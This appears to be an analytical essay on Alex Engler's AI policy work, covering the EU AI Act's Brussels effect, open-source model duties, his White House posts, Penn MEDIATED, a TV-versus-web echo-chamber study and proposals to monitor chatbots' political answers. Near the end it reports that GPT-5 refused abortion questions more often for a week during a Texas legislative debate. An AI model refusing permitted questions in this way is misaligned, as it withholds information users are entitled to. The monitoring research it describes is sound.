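In *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022), a Brookings paper, Engler disputed a claim EU politicians often made, that passing the AI Act first would set a world standard. The paper covers the Brussels effect, in which firms or governments outside Europe adopt EU rules. Engler asked how companies build each kind of AI system and whether a separate European version would be worth the effort.

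A manufacturer of medical devices wants one production line, so it will probably build everything to the European standard, though Engler expected foreign companies and governments to help shape the technical standards. LinkedIn can't easily separate the European part of its international network, so it too would tend to follow EU rules everywhere. But a vendor that builds a separate hiring model for each client can take costly precautions with the models for European clients and skip them elsewhere. Companies would probably disclose on websites worldwide that their chatbots are AI, because the notice costs almost nothing.

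In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung expected the law to have more influence abroad than Engler did. They tentatively concluded that both companies and governments abroad would adopt parts of the EU's rules, and thought this especially likely for large US technology companies with high-risk systems. Engler expected the same of the big platforms, so the disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. They differ mainly over how much of the market works like LinkedIn and how much like the hiring vendor. The market has since become more like LinkedIn, because companies now build many products on a few large general-purpose models, and keeping a separate European version of such a model would be expensive. By Engler's reasoning, rules for those models should have more influence abroad than the ones he was assessing.

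So far few governments have copied the Act. In CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect*, scholars attribute this to the Act's complexity and the EU's decision to move ahead of international negotiations. Those explanations have little to do with how companies build software, so they don't confirm Engler's reasoning, even if his forecast looks accurate. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* also predicts that the Act will have limited influence, but warns that it is too early to measure.

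The test will now take longer. Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported in July 2026 in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The later date applies to AI inside regulated products, where Engler expected the clearest Brussels effect.

### Duties on open-source developers

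In August 2022 Engler criticized a proposal from the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, to put duties on developers of general-purpose AI even when they gave their models away. In *The EU’s attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive*, he argued that the law would already cover such a model once someone used it for hiring or in a dangerous product. He warned that extra duties on developers would add legal risk, which might lead volunteer groups to release nothing, and that the public would then depend on large companies whose models outsiders could not inspect. His best example was Bloom, a language model built by over 900 researchers that worked in 46 human languages.

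Engler thought the exemptions in the Council's draft would fail. One covered models used only for research, but open-source developers want people to use their work. Another required developers to prevent misuse, which they cannot do once anyone can download the model. Brookings discloses under the post that Google is a donor, though his argument was partly aimed at the power of companies like Google.

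People who want duties on developers start from the same fact about downloads. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, points out in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* that nobody can recall a released model and that users can remove its safety guardrails with minimal effort. Rules on applications restrain a company that screens job applicants, but they do little about someone who uses a model for fraud or a cyberattack and never intended to obey them. For that kind of harm, the last chance to act is before release. Engler mentioned disinformation and deepfakes in 2022 but considered them less common than ordinary uses. His argument was reasonable for models like Bloom but has weakened as open models have become more capable.

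The final Act took a middle course. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that lawmakers first planned to regulate only systems with a specific purpose, and added duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the documentation duties but must still respect copyright and summarize their training data. The exemption does not cover the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

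This is closer to Engler's position than the 2022 draft was, but he did not necessarily bring it about. VentureBeat's *EU AI Act’s possible open source regulation sparks Twitter debate* reported that his post set off a debate on Twitter that he had not expected. A coalition paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, cited the post the following year, and GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* (2023) presented that paper as a contribution to the final negotiations. The citation shows that campaigners found his argument useful, but they were also lobbying for themselves, and the negotiators could have reached the same compromise without reading him.

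## The White House and the University of Pennsylvania

Engler joined the government no earlier than autumn 2023. He was still at Brookings when Heilweil interviewed him about CASC on September 8 that year, and he is not on the October 2 staff list of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP, 2023), which includes even interns, fellows and consultants.

According to his University of Pennsylvania biography, he became OSTP's assistant director of AI policy and then director for democracy and technology at the National Security Council (NSC), whose White House staff coordinates foreign and security policy. The biography does not date either post, and later staff lists, event programs and his own statements do not appear to either. If he left when President Biden's term ended in January 2025, he held the two posts for less than sixteen months in total.

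### Two advisory jobs

Neither title meant Engler ran an office. Congress created OSTP in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology. The office also coordinates research programs that several agencies share and helps settle disputes where their responsibilities overlap, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2023). The Senate confirms its director, who for most of Biden's term was Arati Prabhakar. The law allows up to four associate directors, who also need Senate confirmation, but Biden had nominated none by July 2023. Deputy directors and other appointees led the office's six policy teams instead.

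Assistant directors ranked below these team leaders. OSTP's October 2023 list has nearly 40 people with "assistant director" in their titles, covering subjects from nuclear technology to accessibility. More than one worked on AI. Constellation Research's *Diane Staheli* describes an assistant director for AI applications who leads work on AI research for public missions and on managing AI's risks. An assistant director can draft a policy, gather agencies' objections and argue for a version of it, but the president decides whether to sign an executive order, and the agencies write the rules.

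The NSC consists of the president and senior officials such as the secretaries of state and defense. Its staff prepares their decisions and checks that departments carry them out. A director on that staff specializes in a subject or region and usually works under a senior director. Jared Siegel, for example, handled semiconductors, trade and competition with China as director for international economic strategy, according to CSIS's *Jared Siegel*.

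Engler's biographies do not name any document he drafted or negotiation he joined in either job. The only hint is in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (2026), where Penn computer scientist Danaé Metaxa and Engler write that research on auditing AI has informed their "policy analysis and government work," but give no example.

### The executive order on AI

Biden's main AI policy was an executive order he signed on October 30, 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results, and it assigned agencies a long list of tasks, many due within a year. It dealt with security, discrimination and the effects of AI on workers, and Biden wanted it to support international efforts to govern AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Future of AI Governance* (2023).

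Engler cannot have had much to do with writing the order, since he was not on OSTP's staff four weeks earlier. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the White House called Elizabeth Kelly, an economic policy adviser, a "driving force" behind it. The order also could not have put CASC into effect, since that needed an act of Congress. Engler may well have helped carry out the order, since that was a large part of the government's AI work in 2024, but no source connects him by name with any part of it.

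OSTP also promoted uses of AI in 2024. That June, Prabhakar brought leaders together to discuss how AI could serve national goals, according to the White House's *Readout at AI Aspirations leaders project a vision* (2024). The order called for a national security memorandum on AI, which Biden issued in October 2024.

President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. OSTP now has different priorities. Its director, Michael Kratsios, has urged Congress to work toward a single federal AI standard to replace differing state rules, as McKenzie (2026) reported in *Kratsios Calls on Congress to Back Federal AI Strategy*.

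### Running the Penn center

The university announced its Center on Media, Technology, and Democracy, or Penn MEDIATED, in September 2024, eight months before Engler arrived. The center studies how people get information, from television and newspapers to podcasts, online platforms and AI, and how this affects democracy. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Introducing the Penn Center on Media, Technology, and Democracy* puts the center's funding at $10 million. Half comes from the Knight Foundation over five years, and the university provides the rest.

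Two professors direct the center: Duncan Watts, who studies social behavior with large datasets, and Christopher Yoo, who works on law and technology. Engler manages it, and at first his job included building the website. In the center's first newsletter, *Some News, Regrettably in the Form of a Letter*, he asked readers to report bugs to "the lead web developer (me)."

When he joined, Engler promised a fellowship program, research grants, public events and a conference within about a year. The center has since appointed fellows. Its first public event, on October 21, 2025, was about whether the growing number of news sources would break up political echo chambers or destroy the remaining common ground. Engler had announced another for November 14, on generative AI, but Penn MEDIATED's *Events* page lists only the first. The conference was scheduled for August 2026. An early program from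 Penn MEDIATED (2026) lists Engler as a speaker on both days, but the keynote speakers were still undecided.

The first grants went to 12 projects and totaled $160,000, or about $13,000 each. That is enough to pay for a student's time or an experiment, but it is small compared with a $10 million budget. Penn MEDIATED's *A MEDIATED Feed* describes the projects. One is building a searchable archive of digital political advertisements since 2018. Another compares the crimes that national media report with crime statistics, to help explain why people still worry about crime when it is falling. A third tests 21 ways of improving conversations between people who disagree politically.

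Engler also promised a digest of Penn's research, which is now a searchable compendium that summarizes each paper and explains why it matters outside universities. In March 2026 the center brought researchers and advocacy groups together online to compare ways of testing how AI models handle politics. A related dashboard summarizes 71 papers on the subject. The center also joined the Global Network Initiative, a group concerned with free expression and privacy online, and arranged for Penn faculty to help train journalists and human rights workers to investigate online influence campaigns. Amy Gutmann, a former Penn president and US ambassador to Germany, became a faculty advisor.

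### Are echo chambers worse on television?

In his first newsletter, Engler shared research findings he thought readers could use. He wrote that X's recommendation algorithm may show people less but higher-quality news than a chronological feed does, and that AI models used to moderate content disagree markedly about what counts as hate speech. He also wrote that political echo chambers are "far worse for TV news consumers than on social media."

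Watts and Yoo later put this at 17 percent for television and 4 percent online in a newsletter piece, *An Introduction from Center Co-Directors Duncan Watts and Christopher Yoo*. The figures come from *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences* (2022), a study by Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, including Watts.

The study used data from two panels of Americans whom the Nielsen Company pays to let it track their media use. In an average month, Nielsen tracked the television viewing of about 85,000 people in one panel and the web browsing of about 60,000 people on desktop and laptop computers in the other. Together, the panels produced over 3 billion records from 2016 to 2019.

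For each month, the researchers calculated how much of a person's news time went to left-leaning or right-leaning sources. Their looser definition of a partisan news diet required half of that time to go to one side, while the stricter one required 75 percent. Someone who watched ten hours of television news, six of them on Fox News, would meet only the looser definition. The researchers also varied which sources counted as partisan. CNN counted as left-leaning under the looser rule and as centrist under the stricter one, while MSNBC always counted as left-leaning and Fox News as right-leaning. For websites, they used a ranking based on who shared each site's articles on Twitter.

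The table gives the share of all US adults with a partisan news diet in an average month, using either the two loose rules or the two strict ones.

| Rules | Television, left | Television, right | Television, total | Web, left | Web, right | Web, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 8.7% | 8.4% | 17.1% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Strict | 2.1% | 6.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

Television is well ahead either way, and its partisan audiences were also more loyal. About one in four people with a partisan television diet still had it six months later, compared with roughly one in twenty online. Even so, most people in a television echo chamber left it within that time.

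However, the study compared television with websites, and Engler's claim was about social media. The web panel excluded phones and apps. It recorded news from social media only when someone clicked through to a news site, so it missed videos and headlines that people saw in their Facebook feeds. Muise and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that news habits on phones and social media resemble those on desktops. Later research on the 2020 election, which Penn MEDIATED summarizes, found that the news people saw on Facebook depended on their politics.

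The percentages also refer to all adults, so television's lead partly reflects its much larger news audience. Watts and Yoo wrongly describe the 4 percent as a share "of those consuming news primarily online." The loyalty figures are better evidence for Engler's point about television viewers, because they come from following people who already had a partisan news diet.

The study supports a narrower version of Engler's claim: between 2016 and 2019, more Americans got one-sided news from television than from websites on a computer, and the television viewers kept doing so for longer. *Media Fragmentation Analysis*, a later summary by one of the study's authors, seems to contradict Engler. It describes web news as "highly fragmented and ideologically segregated" and television, particularly the broadcast networks, as a shrinking common ground. Engler and the summary could both be right, since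 the partisan viewers mostly watch cable channels.

### Monitoring AI's political answers

Engler's fullest recent account of his views is the August 2026 article with Metaxa, which the Carnegie Endowment published. It is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In a February 2026 poll they cite, 39 percent of US voters said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates or elections. Experiments have also found these models' political messages to be as persuasive as those ordinary people write.

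Metaxa and Engler think persuasion by an AI model can help or harm people, depending on whether the model's information is better or worse than what they would otherwise read. The evidence they cite is mixed. In one experiment, people learned as much about political issues from chatbots as from Google Search. But when NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten leading models on false news claims in late 2025, the models endorsed the claims 35 percent of the time. Companies have since replaced many of those models, which illustrates the article's main concern that a single test soon goes out of date.

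A model's answers vary at random and can change when a company alters the model's instructions without announcing it. Many answers disappear once the user closes the page, so researchers cannot later find out what voters read before an election. The same model may also behave differently in another company's product, or with a user whose earlier conversations it has stored. Metaxa and Engler therefore want researchers to ask models the same questions every day or week and save the answers.

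Metaxa's project AI Watchman already does this weekly for hundreds of topics. In September 2025, while Texas legislators were debating a bill to restrict abortion medication, it recorded GPT-5 refusing questions about abortion more often. The refusal rate returned to normal a week later. Metaxa and Engler accept that this does not prove OpenAI changed the model because of the bill, but nobody could have asked whether it did without regular records.

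The work is expensive because answers vary so much. Metaxa and Engler found that researchers need to repeat each question 15 to 25 times for a reliable result. At 20 repetitions each, 300 questions would require 6,000 answers a week for one model in one language. Metaxa and Engler ask AI companies to give researchers cheaper access, and universities and foundations to share the cost of a common system. They also want Congress to protect researchers from lawsuits by the companies they study.

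Repeating standard questions would catch changes over time but reveal less about personalized answers. To study those, researchers would need to imitate many kinds of users or recruit real ones, which would cost more and raise privacy problems. But outside monitoring does not depend on companies handing over their records. Engler had earlier argued for opening platforms' data to researchers, and he and Metaxa now say two decades of social media have shown that companies will not reliably share it. They also have a stake in the proposal, since Engler's center helps fund AI Watchman and is building a larger monitoring system with Metaxa and partners at Princeton.

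The article is more openly political than most of Engler's Brookings work. Metaxa and Engler call a Trump administration order on the AI models that federal agencies buy "misguided and harmful." They also question whether AI companies should aim for political neutrality, partly because echo chambers and misinformation are more common on the American right. The television study only partly supports the claim about echo chambers. Under its loose rules the two sides are almost equal, and the right is far ahead only if CNN counts as centrist. The evidence on misinformation is stronger, as the Facebook research found that a small group of mostly older and more conservative users did much to spread it. Metaxa and Engler do not propose an alternative to neutrality. They say there is no objective answer, and that the public needs better evidence to judge the choices companies are already making.
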